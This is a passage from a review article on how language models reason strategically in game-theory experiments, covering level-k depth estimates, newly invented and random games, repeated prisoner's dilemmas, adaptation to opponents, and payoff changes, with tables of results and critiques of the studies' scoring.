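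Kader and Lee's experiment gives some evidence of how many steps ahead models reason. They asked six models for 100 independent guesses each in an 11-player contest, then changed the multiplier. Three were standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and three were early reasoning models (o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). The newest model dates from May 2025. The table gives the fitted τ for each multiplier, with estimates from older human experiments in the last row.

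| Player | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 |

The reasoning models mostly have higher estimates, and Kader and Lee conclude that strategic reasoning emerged with them. But every model's estimate falls when the multiplier changes from the famous 2/3 to 1/2, although halving a number is no harder than taking two-thirds of it. GPT-4's estimate drops from 2.39 to 0.56. One would expect this pattern if part of the performance at 2/3 were recall.

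The collapse at a multiplier of 4/3 is weaker evidence than it looks. With that multiplier, the guesses rise with each level of reasoning (50, 66.7, 88.9, then the maximum of 100), and Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly seen versions in which the guesses fall. However, people do badly too, with an estimated τ of 0.36, and an earlier human experiment with a multiplier of 1.3 also gave a τ of zero.

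The highest estimate, 7.09 for o1-preview, comes from a contest with only two players. The lower number always wins in that version, so a player who notices this can choose 0 without predicting the opponent's choice or reasoning seven steps ahead.

Kader and Lee also used two less famous games. In a two-person guessing game where the players have different multipliers, o1-preview's τ was 2.84 and people's was 1.78. In the 11–20 money request game, each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus 20 more for asking exactly one less than the other player. A level-0 player makes the safe choice of 20, and players at levels 1, 2 and 3 ask for 19, 18 and 17. People's τ in this game was 3.14, while that of the best model, again o1-preview, was 1.21. So whether these models reason more deeply than people depends on the game.

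### One model, many depths

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, found the same instability on a larger scale. They ran 22 models from 2024 and early 2025 through 13 games, 30 times each. Their formula combines the cognitive hierarchy with quantal response. A player at step k has precision λ = γk, where γ is a separate parameter for each game. γ is meant to account for the game's difficulty, so that τ measures only depth of reasoning.

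The estimates of τ still varied widely. For o1-preview, it was 4.74 in the basic competitive game and 0.14 in the basic mixed-motive game, a category whose standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.08 in the competitive game and 4.23 in a cooperation game with high payoffs.

Some of this variation probably has causes other than depth of reasoning. Like the plain logit, this formula cannot produce cooperation above 50% in a prisoner's dilemma, so an agent that cooperates out of concern for the other player gets a τ near zero, as would an agent that can't reason. At the high end, several models share the value 4.225 in the games with hidden information about the opponent. Jia and colleagues attribute shared top scores to models reaching the optimal strategy every time, so these scores measure consistency more than the number of steps.

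Chain-of-thought prompting had mixed effects. Claude 3 Opus's estimated τ rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic competitive game but fell from 3.39 to 0.27 in the basic cooperation game. Jia and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a modest gain for models that start with low estimates. They also found that describing the player's background could change the estimate. GPT-4o's τ was higher when the player was given female traits than male ones, a difference the payoffs don't explain.

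Even a stable average would leave out part of what the cognitive hierarchy describes, which is a population of different types. Teo ran Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes at several sampling temperatures and compared their spread of choices with people's. Raising the temperature could partly match the width of the human spread, but Teo argues that it scatters answers around one level instead of producing a mixture of levels. This matters for anyone using copies of a model as substitutes for human subjects. (Teo also suggests that the level stays fixed over many rounds, which belongs with repeated play.)

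### Removing the names from the games

A direct way to test for recall is to use games nobody has written about. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated random payoff tables for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They asked the model for each player's equilibrium strategy as a list of probabilities. They scored each answer by its exploitability, the total the two players could gain by switching to best responses, which is zero only at an equilibrium. An answer succeeded if its exploitability, rescaled to the range of the payoffs, was below 0.10.

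Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, gave perfect answers on textbook games. On the anonymous tables it succeeded in 34% of 2×2 games, 18% of 3×3 games and 2% of 5×5 games, even though Nie and colleagues counted the best of four attempts. A crude rule, picking the single action whose worst outcome is least bad, succeeded in 72%, 74% and 28% of these games, respectively. Showing the model three solved examples lowered its 2×2 success to 10%, which Nie and colleagues interpret as a sign that it was matching templates.

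The same model did better after training on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games, succeeding in 61% of 5×5 games, a size not included in its training. Nie and colleagues also expanded 3×3 games to 12×12 by adding dominated actions, which a player can discard one after another. The trained model solved 95% of these games but only about 1% of ordinary random 12×12 games. It had apparently learned to ignore the dominated actions, which is a form of step-by-step strategic reasoning.

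Recall may not explain all of the original gap, because the anonymous task also requires exact probabilities in a strict format. When Nie and colleagues gave it to the larger Qwen3-32B, only 8% of the outputs were valid, so they did not treat that result as a test of reasoning. The study is deliberately narrow, and results from a 9-billion-parameter model provide little evidence about what the strongest systems compute.

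### Games that give each depth its own action

Random tables deal with recall but don't show how many steps a player took. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, set out to solve both problems. They call a game level-K distinguishable if the actions of levels 0 to K are all different, a condition needed for each action to reveal a single depth of reasoning.

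A simple division game fails this condition. Suppose two players each claim some of ten books, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than ten. If a level 0 player claims seven, a level 1 player does best by claiming the remaining three. A level 2 player expects a claim of three and so claims seven. Their choice is then indistinguishable from that of a level 0 player, who doesn't reason about the other player at all. Zhang and Sarkar point out that earlier work on language models used a negotiation game with this flaw.

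In Ring 11–20, a game the researchers invented, five players sit in a ring and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20. A player earns that number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than the left neighbour's, plus 3 if it is exactly 7 more than the right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. The best response to neighbours who pick 20 is 17, which earns 27, and the next two steps of reasoning lead to picks of 14 and 11.

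The pattern of subtracting 3 breaks at level 4. Against neighbours who pick 11, picking 8 earns 8 + 10 = 18, picking 20 earns 20, and picking 18 earns 18 + 3 = 21. So the level-4 action is 18, and the full sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, before returning to 20. A model that keeps subtracting 3 would continue with 8, 5 and 2, and would be wrong from level 4 onward.

The other three games are adaptations of known ones:

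- In a modified 11–20 game, players ask for 50 to 70, with a bonus of 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent and 8 for asking exactly 1 less. The levels go 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50.
- In an all-pay auction, both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins 12. The levels go 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10.
- In a Nash demand game, two players demand shares of 20. If the demands fit, both get what they asked for. Otherwise the lower demander gets 80% of the demand and the other gets nothing. The levels go 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 11, then 9.

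In these three a model could extrapolate from the first two values, which makes the ring game the most informative.

Zhang and Sarkar tested four 2026 models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. The opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, and the correct play was one level higher, from depth 1 to depth 10. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past actions and had to infer the level from them. Each model played each combination 20 times.

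The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent chose exactly the right action, first when the level was described and then when the agent had to infer it. It uses the least noisy of the three kinds of history that Zhang and Sarkar tried. The ring game has no scores at depth 10, where the correct action is the same as the level-0 action.

| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
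|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

### When the prompt describes the opponent's level

When given a description of their opponent, three of the four models were right most of the time, even far beyond the four or so levels that experiments on people usually cover. The ring game suggests that they did iterate, because a model that just kept subtracting 3 could have been right at only three of the nine scored depths.

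Claude Sonnet 4.6 was exactly right much less often, in 49% of trials of the modified 11–20 game, but it was within one level in 99%. To find out why, Zhang and Sarkar checked each step and the length of the chains of values in the models' reasoning, such as 70, 68, 66. Sonnet got each best response right, but its chains were too short. Against a level-5 opponent, for example, the chain should reach the opponent's action, 60, so the correct answer is 58. A player who counts one level too few stops at 62 and answers 60.

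Sonnet's shortfall begins beyond depth 4, where the wording of the prompt also changes. The prompt describes opponents up to level 3 in ordinary language ("a moderately sophisticated thinker") and states the level as a number for higher ones. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of depth. Sonnet may have miscounted because of how the prompt numbered the levels.

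The models' stated reasoning also agreed with their actions. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted what each model said it expected the opponent to do, without seeing the action that model chose. The depth implied by that belief was almost identical to the depth of the action across the range. In contrast, a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that smaller models' stated beliefs and intentions in the beauty contest did not match. Zhang and Sarkar left out trials in which either depth was unclear, so they say the agreement is an upper estimate.

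These results show that a model can carry out up to ten steps when told how many to take, but not how many it would take unprompted or whether it can choose the right number for a particular opponent.

### When the model has to infer the level

When models had only past actions to work from, their accuracy stayed high in the modified 11–20 game but fell to between 55% and 66% in the ring game and to 2.5% or less in the Nash demand game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that inferring depth of reasoning from behaviour is much harder for models than reasoning about a described opponent.

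Much of the drop may come from the scoring, though. Zhang and Sarkar generated the histories with a quantal response formula, so the opponents made mistakes. Under this formula, a level-1 opponent in the Nash demand game demands 19 in about 41% of past games, 18 in 24%, and lower amounts in most of the rest. Zhang and Sarkar score 18 as the correct reply because it is the best response to 19. But a demand of 18 earns nothing against an opponent who demands 18 or 17. Against the whole distribution, 18 earns about 5.9 on average, while 15 earns about 10.5, the most of any demand.

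The prompt told the models to maximise their payoff, but a model that did so perfectly would score zero here, even if near misses counted. In the all-pay auction, the best bid against a level-1 history is 3, but the scoring counts 2 as correct. This gap fits the paper's finding that accuracy in the auction was at most 18%, while 77.5% to 89.5% of answers were within one level of the target.

At depth 10 in the modified 11–20 game, the models correctly identified the opponent's usual action, 52, but asked for 70 instead of 50 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 default, but the same calculation shows that 70 has the higher average payoff. By their formula, the opponent plays 52 only about 76% of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 68.3 on average, while asking for 70 always earns 70. The ring game has a similar problem at some depths. Counting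 how often the models chose these better replies in the logs that Zhang and Sarkar released would show how much of the drop is real.

Zhang and Sarkar also checked whether the models engaged in what the paper calls mentalizing, which means writing explicitly about the opponent's view of them, as in "the opponent expects me to choose X".

| Model | Accuracy without mentalizing | Accuracy with mentalizing | Share of trials with mentalizing |
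|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 10.4% | 21.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.7% | 20.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 12.4% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.3% | 40.3% | 6.0% |

Every model was more accurate when it mentalized, and three were roughly twice as accurate. This is a correlation, and the figures pool games whose accuracy ranges from about 1% to 90%, so the difference could arise just from models mentalizing more in the easier games. Zhang and Sarkar add that better models mentalize more, but the table doesn't support this. Sonnet mentalized least but had the highest overall accuracy when its two accuracy figures are combined, about 21% compared with 17% or 18% for the others.

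An experiment that made models reason about other players' thoughts in some trials and not in others would be more convincing. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) similarly argues that most studies test whether models show strategic reasoning without isolating the mechanism. It suggests varying how strongly the players' choices depend on one another.

### New games and the models of autumn 2026

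None of these level-k studies includes the strongest models of autumn 2026. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *GENSTRAT*. They built a program that generates new two-player card games with betting and hidden cards. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. Nine of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, played in April and May 2026. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, played in September.

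Shadarevian and colleagues computed exact equilibria for 27 games and had ten of the models play against the equilibrium strategies. The five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose an action as good as the best available in 99.1% of its decisions. A program had newly generated the games, so the models can't have memorised the solutions, although general knowledge of poker may have helped. Recall of famous games could explain Qwen3.5-9B's results, but it can't explain this performance.

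Playing well does not require deep reasoning about the opponent. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does. Shadarevian and colleagues had a model rate 9,778 written explanations of moves. In the games that most called for reasoning, higher winnings went with reasoning about hidden cards and planning ahead, but not with reasoning about the opponent. Each match was a single deal and the agents had no memory of earlier ones, so they could learn little about the opponent.

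To measure how much it helps to know an opponent's strategy, they had models play against fixed programs, with and without the program's strategy in the prompt. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best, GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with the strategy and 0.81 without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71. (Values just above 1 reflect luck in the deals.) The much weaker Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 both ways. Without relying on Zhang and Sarkar's scoring, these results support their broader point that strong models respond almost perfectly when they know the opponent's strategy and less well when they have to guess it. The comparison did not include the three September models.

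*TextCraft* (2026), a text-based strategy game, offers a brief look at how two language-model agents reason about an opponent during play. In its three wins against GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 noticed that Astra was building units called marauders, named strikers as the counter in its reasoning and ordered them. In one game it saw a marauder at tick 37 of the game clock and ordered a striker at tick 38. But it also built strikers in six games it lost, so finding the counter was not enough to win. In another game, when Astra switched to soldiers, Fable ordered marauders against them, and Astra later switched to strikers. Fable placed each of these orders in response to units it had already seen, which requires one step of reasoning about the opponent, whereas preparing for Astra's next switch would have required at least two.

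## Repeated play and adapting to an opponent

An agent that meets the same opponent many times can learn from the opponent's moves and influence them. But game theory predicts that perfectly rational players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma will defect in every round if they know how many rounds there will be.

The argument is called backward induction because it starts from the last round. Suppose the dilemma tabulated earlier lasts ten rounds. In round 10 there is no later round to influence, so both players defect, as they would in a one-shot game. Both can foresee this in round 9, and nothing they do then can change it, so they defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Each player ends with 10 points, although each would have got 20 if both had always cooperated.

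Backward induction applies only when both players know which round is last. Pechon-Elkins and Chun hid the number of rounds from their models, so the first version of their paper was wrong to use backward induction to judge the models' cooperation.

People often cooperate even when they know the length of the game. Two results from the 1980s explain how this could happen among players who maximise their own payoffs, one by limiting the players' strategies and the other by limiting what they know about each other.

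### Players who cannot count to the last round

Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, treats each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, each of which specifies an action. The other player's move determines which state comes next. Tit-for-Tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, needs two states.

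A player needs 100 states to count 99 rounds of cooperation and defect in the hundredth. Suppose both players have fewer than 100 states, and each plans to cooperate until the other defects and then to defect forever. Neither can then wait until the last round to defect for the first time. Defecting in round 99 gains 1 point in that round but loses 1 in round 100, so it brings no net gain, and defecting earlier is worse. Since neither player can gain by deviating, cooperation is an equilibrium.

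Neyman's theorem also covers much larger automata. Neyman later restated it in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*: for any positive integer k, there is a number T₀ such that, if the game has T ≥ T₀ rounds and both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium in mixed strategies gives payoffs within 1/k of those from mutual cooperation. If 1,000 rounds are enough for k = 3, the theorem covers automata with between ten and a billion states.

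A machine with a billion states could easily count to 1,000, but in equilibrium the players must follow a complicated pattern of moves and are punished for mistakes. Keeping track of the pattern uses up the states they would need for counting. But Neyman shows that once the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the game, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as for players with unlimited states, so defection returns.

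This explanation rarely fits experiments with language models, because the prompt usually gives the current round and the total. It would fit better if the prompt contained only the last few moves and no round number. After enough mutual cooperation, the prompt would then be the same in every round.

### A small doubt about the opponent

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, let players calculate without limit, but the column player thinks there is a probability q, which may be tiny, that the row player can only play Tit-for-Tat. The result concerns sequential equilibria, in which every choice is optimal given the player's beliefs at that point, and beliefs follow Bayes's rule where possible. In every such equilibrium, the number of rounds in which anyone defects is below a limit that depends on q and the payoffs but not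 on the length of the game. The theorem assumes that taking turns to exploit each other earns less than mutual cooperation, as it does in the dilemma above.

In any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on, the players cooperate until the final stretch. With the payoffs above, the formula limits that stretch to 3 + 8/q rounds. If q is 0.1, the limit is 83 rounds, so the players cooperate for at least the first 917 rounds of a 1,000-round game.

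In a simpler case, an opponent plays Tit-for-Tat with probability q and otherwise always defects, and the game has n rounds. A player could cooperate until the opponent defects, and defect in the last round regardless. Compared with constant defection, this earns n − 1 more points against Tit-for-Tat and 1 less against the defector. It is therefore worth trying if q(n − 1) > 1 − q, or equivalently n > 1/q. With q = 0.1, it is worth trying in any game longer than ten rounds.

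A selfish row player can foresee that if it defects, it will reveal that it is not limited to Tit-for-Tat, and both players will defect from then on. It does better by imitating Tit-for-Tat until near the end.

Cooperation can continue even if both players know that the row player is selfish. If the row player is unsure whether the column player knows this, it still has a reason to pretend otherwise, and the column player gains by pretending to believe it. Both players would defect in every round only if the row player's selfishness were common knowledge.

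The result is weaker if the doubt is about whether a player enjoys mutual cooperation, a kind of doubt that may be closer to what an opponent has about a language model. Kreps and colleagues found that cooperation then requires both players to be uncertain about each other, and that it is only one of several possible equilibria.

### Rock-paper-scissors and a habit after losing

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested how models adapt in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. They repeated experiments that other researchers had done with people, using GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all of which are now old.

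In this version of rock-paper-scissors, beating scissors with rock earned 4 points and other wins earned 3. The equilibrium is to play paper half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Both people and models chose the three moves about equally often. This is weak evidence of poor reasoning, because the instructions did not give the payoffs and players had to learn them from the results.

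The next move depended significantly on the result of the previous round for 36 of 90 people and in 63 of 126 model runs. Those 36 people used several rules, such as repeating a winning move and changing a losing one, while the models in those 63 runs mostly shared one rule. After a loss, they switched to the move that their last move would have beaten, often more than 60% of the time. For example, a model that lost with paper against scissors would play rock next, which is the best response if the opponent repeats scissors.

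Zheng and colleagues then introduced two bots that followed their own rules 80% of the time after a win or a loss. One repeated its move after winning, so the models' habit was the right response to it. Over 50 rounds, the models won an average of 4.50 more rounds than this bot, compared with 2.01 more for people. The other bot switched after winning to the move it had just beaten. For example, after beating paper with scissors it usually played paper, which beats the rock that the models tended to choose. People won an average of 6.42 more rounds than this bot, while the models won 6.44 fewer.

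The habit therefore accounts for much of both results, and the models' success against the first bot is not evidence that they had worked out its rule. People adapted to the second bot by repeating winning moves over 20 percentage points more often, while the models hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1 did worst, finishing 20.33 wins behind, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a reasoning model, finished slightly ahead. With only three runs per model and bot, the ranking is uncertain.

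### A future that may not come

Zheng and colleagues compared prisoner's dilemma games of one, two or four rounds with games that continued after each round with a stated probability, and matched the average lengths. The table shows how often players cooperated.

| Average length | People, fixed end | Models, fixed end | People, random end | Models, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10.3% | 16.2% | 9.2% | 33.3% |
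| 2 rounds | 10.1% | 21.4% | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| 4 rounds | 21.4% | 24.0% | 37.6% | 37.8% |

In the first row, the random-end game has no chance of continuing, so both versions last exactly one round. People treated them alike, but the models cooperated twice as often in the random-end version. Zheng and colleagues conclude that wording about the future triggers a rule of thumb in the models.

Almost all of the increase in the averages came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rose from 37.5% to 100%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rose from 25% to 62.5%. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 nearly always defected in every version.

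People also cooperated more as the chance of another round rose from 50% to 75%, while the models' average cooperation rate stayed flat. The increase among people makes sense given the payoffs, which were 65 points a round for mutual cooperation, 35 for mutual defection and 100 for exploiting a cooperator. Even if one defection ends cooperation for good, a player gains by defecting unless the chance of another round is at least 35/65, or about 54%. Perfectly rational players could therefore sustain constant cooperation at 75% but not at 50%.

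### GPT-4 and taking turns

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments that shaped much of the later work. GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models played 1,224 ten-round games, each with two players and two actions. Each model's score was its share of the points it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4 scored 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family and 0.80 in the family that includes Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to go out together but prefer different events.

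In the prisoner's dilemma, when an opponent defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, but it was also the best response, because defecting earned 90 points over the nine remaining rounds and cooperating would have earned 72. A high score in this game therefore doesn't mean that a model cooperated. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

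GPT-4's play in Battle of the Sexes is harder to defend. People often solve this game by taking turns, so Akata and colleagues programmed an opponent that alternated between the two events. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the players met in only five of the ten rounds. Each meeting earned GPT-4 10 points at its favourite event or 7 at the other, so it finished with 50 points, when following the alternation would have earned it 85.

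GPT-4 could predict the opponent's moves when asked, and its coordination improved when the prompt made it state a prediction before choosing. The original problem was therefore that it did not use its predictions when choosing. This prompting method, called social chain-of-thought, also helped it coordinate and cooperate more successfully with human players, who were more likely to think they were playing a person.

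### Last rounds in newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It uses the same style of prompt with 25 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, though not the strongest models of autumn 2026. Coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. However, these rates combine Battle of the Sexes with other games, including matching pennies, in which one player wants the choices to differ, so they don't show whether newer models can take turns. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still relies on the GPT-4 result for this point.

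Affonso's last-round results are clearer. People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length. Across ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1 and stayed above 54% through round 9, then dropped to zero in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 started at about 99% and ended at 56.9%. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7% throughout.

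GPT-5 Nano's play matches full backward induction, but the model adapts badly. With Affonso's payoffs, always defecting against Tit-for-Tat earns 14 points in ten rounds, while cooperating until the last round earns 32. Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's pattern to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues describe. That explanation is possible, but their limit on defection is too loose to guarantee cooperation in most ten-round games. The tests also included Tit-for-Tat opponents, against which cooperating until the last round is simply the best response.

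Affonso suggests that Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not apply backward induction. The fall to 57% could be unrelated to the approaching end. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. If those rates held in every round, it would cooperate 57% of the time whenever about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in the previous round.

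The paper also calls Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they cooperated less than 3% of the time immediately after a defection. But Tit-for-Tat never cooperates immediately after a defection either, and it forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again. A better test of whether a model holds grudges would be how it plays after the opponent returns to cooperation.

### Contributions that do not decline

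In the public goods game, people typically start by giving about half their money and then give less each round. Teo's study of Qwen 2.5 models, introduced in the discussion of level-k reasoning, also looked for this decline. Groups of four played ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. Teo tested 360 combinations of model size, temperature, instruction tuning (training to follow requests), framing and numerical precision.

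Instruction tuning had the largest effect on the opening contribution, raising it. Teo suggests that tuning makes the model cooperate by default. Higher temperature mainly made the opening choices more varied. Larger models did not open with significantly lower contributions, but they settled at lower ones in the second half of the game. Numerical precision had no consistent effect.

Some settings affected the trend over time, but almost never enough to make contributions fall. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24, depending on model size. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model gave its usual amount at all but one temperature. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a level of reasoning associated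 with the type of game and keep using it, instead of updating beliefs or reasoning backward from the end.

A flat trend is not enough to establish this. In a separate test, Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model what the others would give on average. For each extra token in that average, the model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. Contributions can stay flat even when players respond to each other this way. If four players each give 5 tokens plus half the others' average, and all start at 10, they will keep giving 10 every round. Teo's groups may have stayed flat for the same reason, since they consisted of copies with the same settings, whereas human groups include free riders who pull the average down. Adding a free rider to the group would test this explanation. The lack of a drop in the last round is stronger evidence, but only for these small models,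 since Gemini 3 Pro does give less in the last round.

### Why models adapt poorly

A language model can adapt to an opponent during a game even though its weights don't change, because it can respond to the history in its prompt. Tit-for-Tat is similarly a fixed rule that responds to every move. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents can approach equilibrium in infinitely repeated games without any change in weights, if they update their beliefs and choose good responses to those beliefs.

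Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, observed some of this updating in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model. The model played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed strategies and could see the last ten rounds. The researchers measured its belief about the opponent after each sentence of its chain of thought. When the opponent always cooperated, the model usually identified this strategy by rounds 11 to 20 and began to defect, which is the best response.

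The model did worse against Tit-for-Tat. It ended almost half the rounds with a wrong belief, and in 94.6% of those it had reached the right answer earlier in the same chain of thought and then abandoned it. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook Tit-for-Tat for constant defection. After ten such rounds, the record in the prompt is the same for both strategies, so better inference would not help. To tell them apart, the model would have to cooperate once and see how the opponent responds. With the payoffs above, it would lose 1 point by doing this, but if the opponent were Tit-for-Tat, it would regain that point in the next round by continuing to cooperate.

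Models also use history poorly. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play*, trained simple statistical models to read estimates of hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy, from the internal activations of three open language models. These estimates were more accurate than those the language models stated in four of five tests. But they gave too much weight to the first and latest moves and drifted further from Bayes's rule as games went on. Even so, choosing the best action given the internal estimates would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. The prompt for the repeated games asked for only a letter as the answer, so this may not apply to models that reason before they act.

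The cooperation rates of Affonso's models in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Fixed weights and long histories can't explain these differences, because every model had fixed weights and played short games whose full history it could see. Habits or preferences from training are the more likely cause. Teo's comparison of Qwen models with and without instruction tuning supports this explanation, although we can't tell from Affonso's data which part of training matters.

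An opponent that changes its rule halfway through the game would help distinguish these explanations. If a model predicts the new behaviour but keeps playing as before, the problem is in how it chooses its moves. If it still predicts the old behaviour, it has not used the history well. The experimenter should ask for the prediction in a separate copy of the conversation, because Akata and colleagues found that asking for it first changes the model's move.

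## How agents respond to payoffs, instructions and framing

An agent that predicts its opponent correctly can still choose either move, depending on its goal. Experimenters often assume that its goal is to score as many points as possible. But besides listing the payoffs, a prompt may state a different goal, and it always describes the game using a particular story or vocabulary. If a model cooperates, the payoffs, the stated goal or the description could be the reason, so researchers have to vary them separately.

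### New payoffs in familiar games

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep playing the old solutions to two well-known games when the payoffs change. The researchers told the models to maximise their points. In the 16-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 4 points and mutual defection 2, while a lone defector got 6 and a lone cooperator 1. In the altered version, mutual cooperation gave each player 6 and a lone defector got 4.

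This change turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 5q + 1 and defecting earns 2q + 2, so cooperating is better whenever q is above 1/3.

The table gives average totals over five games with the basic prompt. The opponent was either a copy of the same model or a program that alternated between defecting and cooperating.

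| Model | Dilemma, copy | Stag hunt, copy | Dilemma, alternating | Stag hunt, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 96.0 | 54.2 | 51.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0 | 96.0 | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 64.0 | 96.0 | 52.8 | 50.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 84.4 | 55.8 | 52.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 32.0 | 68.0 | 63.4 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.8 | 43.8 | 62.6 | 47.8 |
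| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 96.0 | 52.0 | 51.4 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 66.2 | 53.8 | 44.2 |

Georgousis and colleagues conclude that many models adapted to the new payoffs, often scoring close to the maximum of 96 against copies of themselves. But the four models that scored 96 had also cooperated in every round of the original game, so they may have made the same choices without taking the change into account.

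The alternating program is a better test. In the original game, the best reply is to defect every time, which earns 64. In the stag hunt, the best reply is to match each of the program's moves, which also earns 64, while constant defection earns 48 and tossing a coin earns 52 on average. No model averaged more than 52 in the stag hunt with the basic prompt, and the highest average with any prompt was 58. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking scored close to 64 in the original game and about 48 in the stag hunt, which is what they would earn by defecting almost every time in both. Failing to spot the pattern doesn't fully explain the low stag hunt scores, because a player who noticed only that the program cooperated half the time would have earned 56 by always cooperating.

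DeepSeek-R1's low scores against its copies are harder to call an error, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the stag hunt. In one set of five games, it averaged 44.8 points with a standard deviation of 28.7, almost exactly what four games of constant mutual defection and one of constant cooperation would produce. Defecting was a best response in those four games, but it was a pessimistic opening move, since a player who thought the other equally likely to cooperate or defect would have cooperated.

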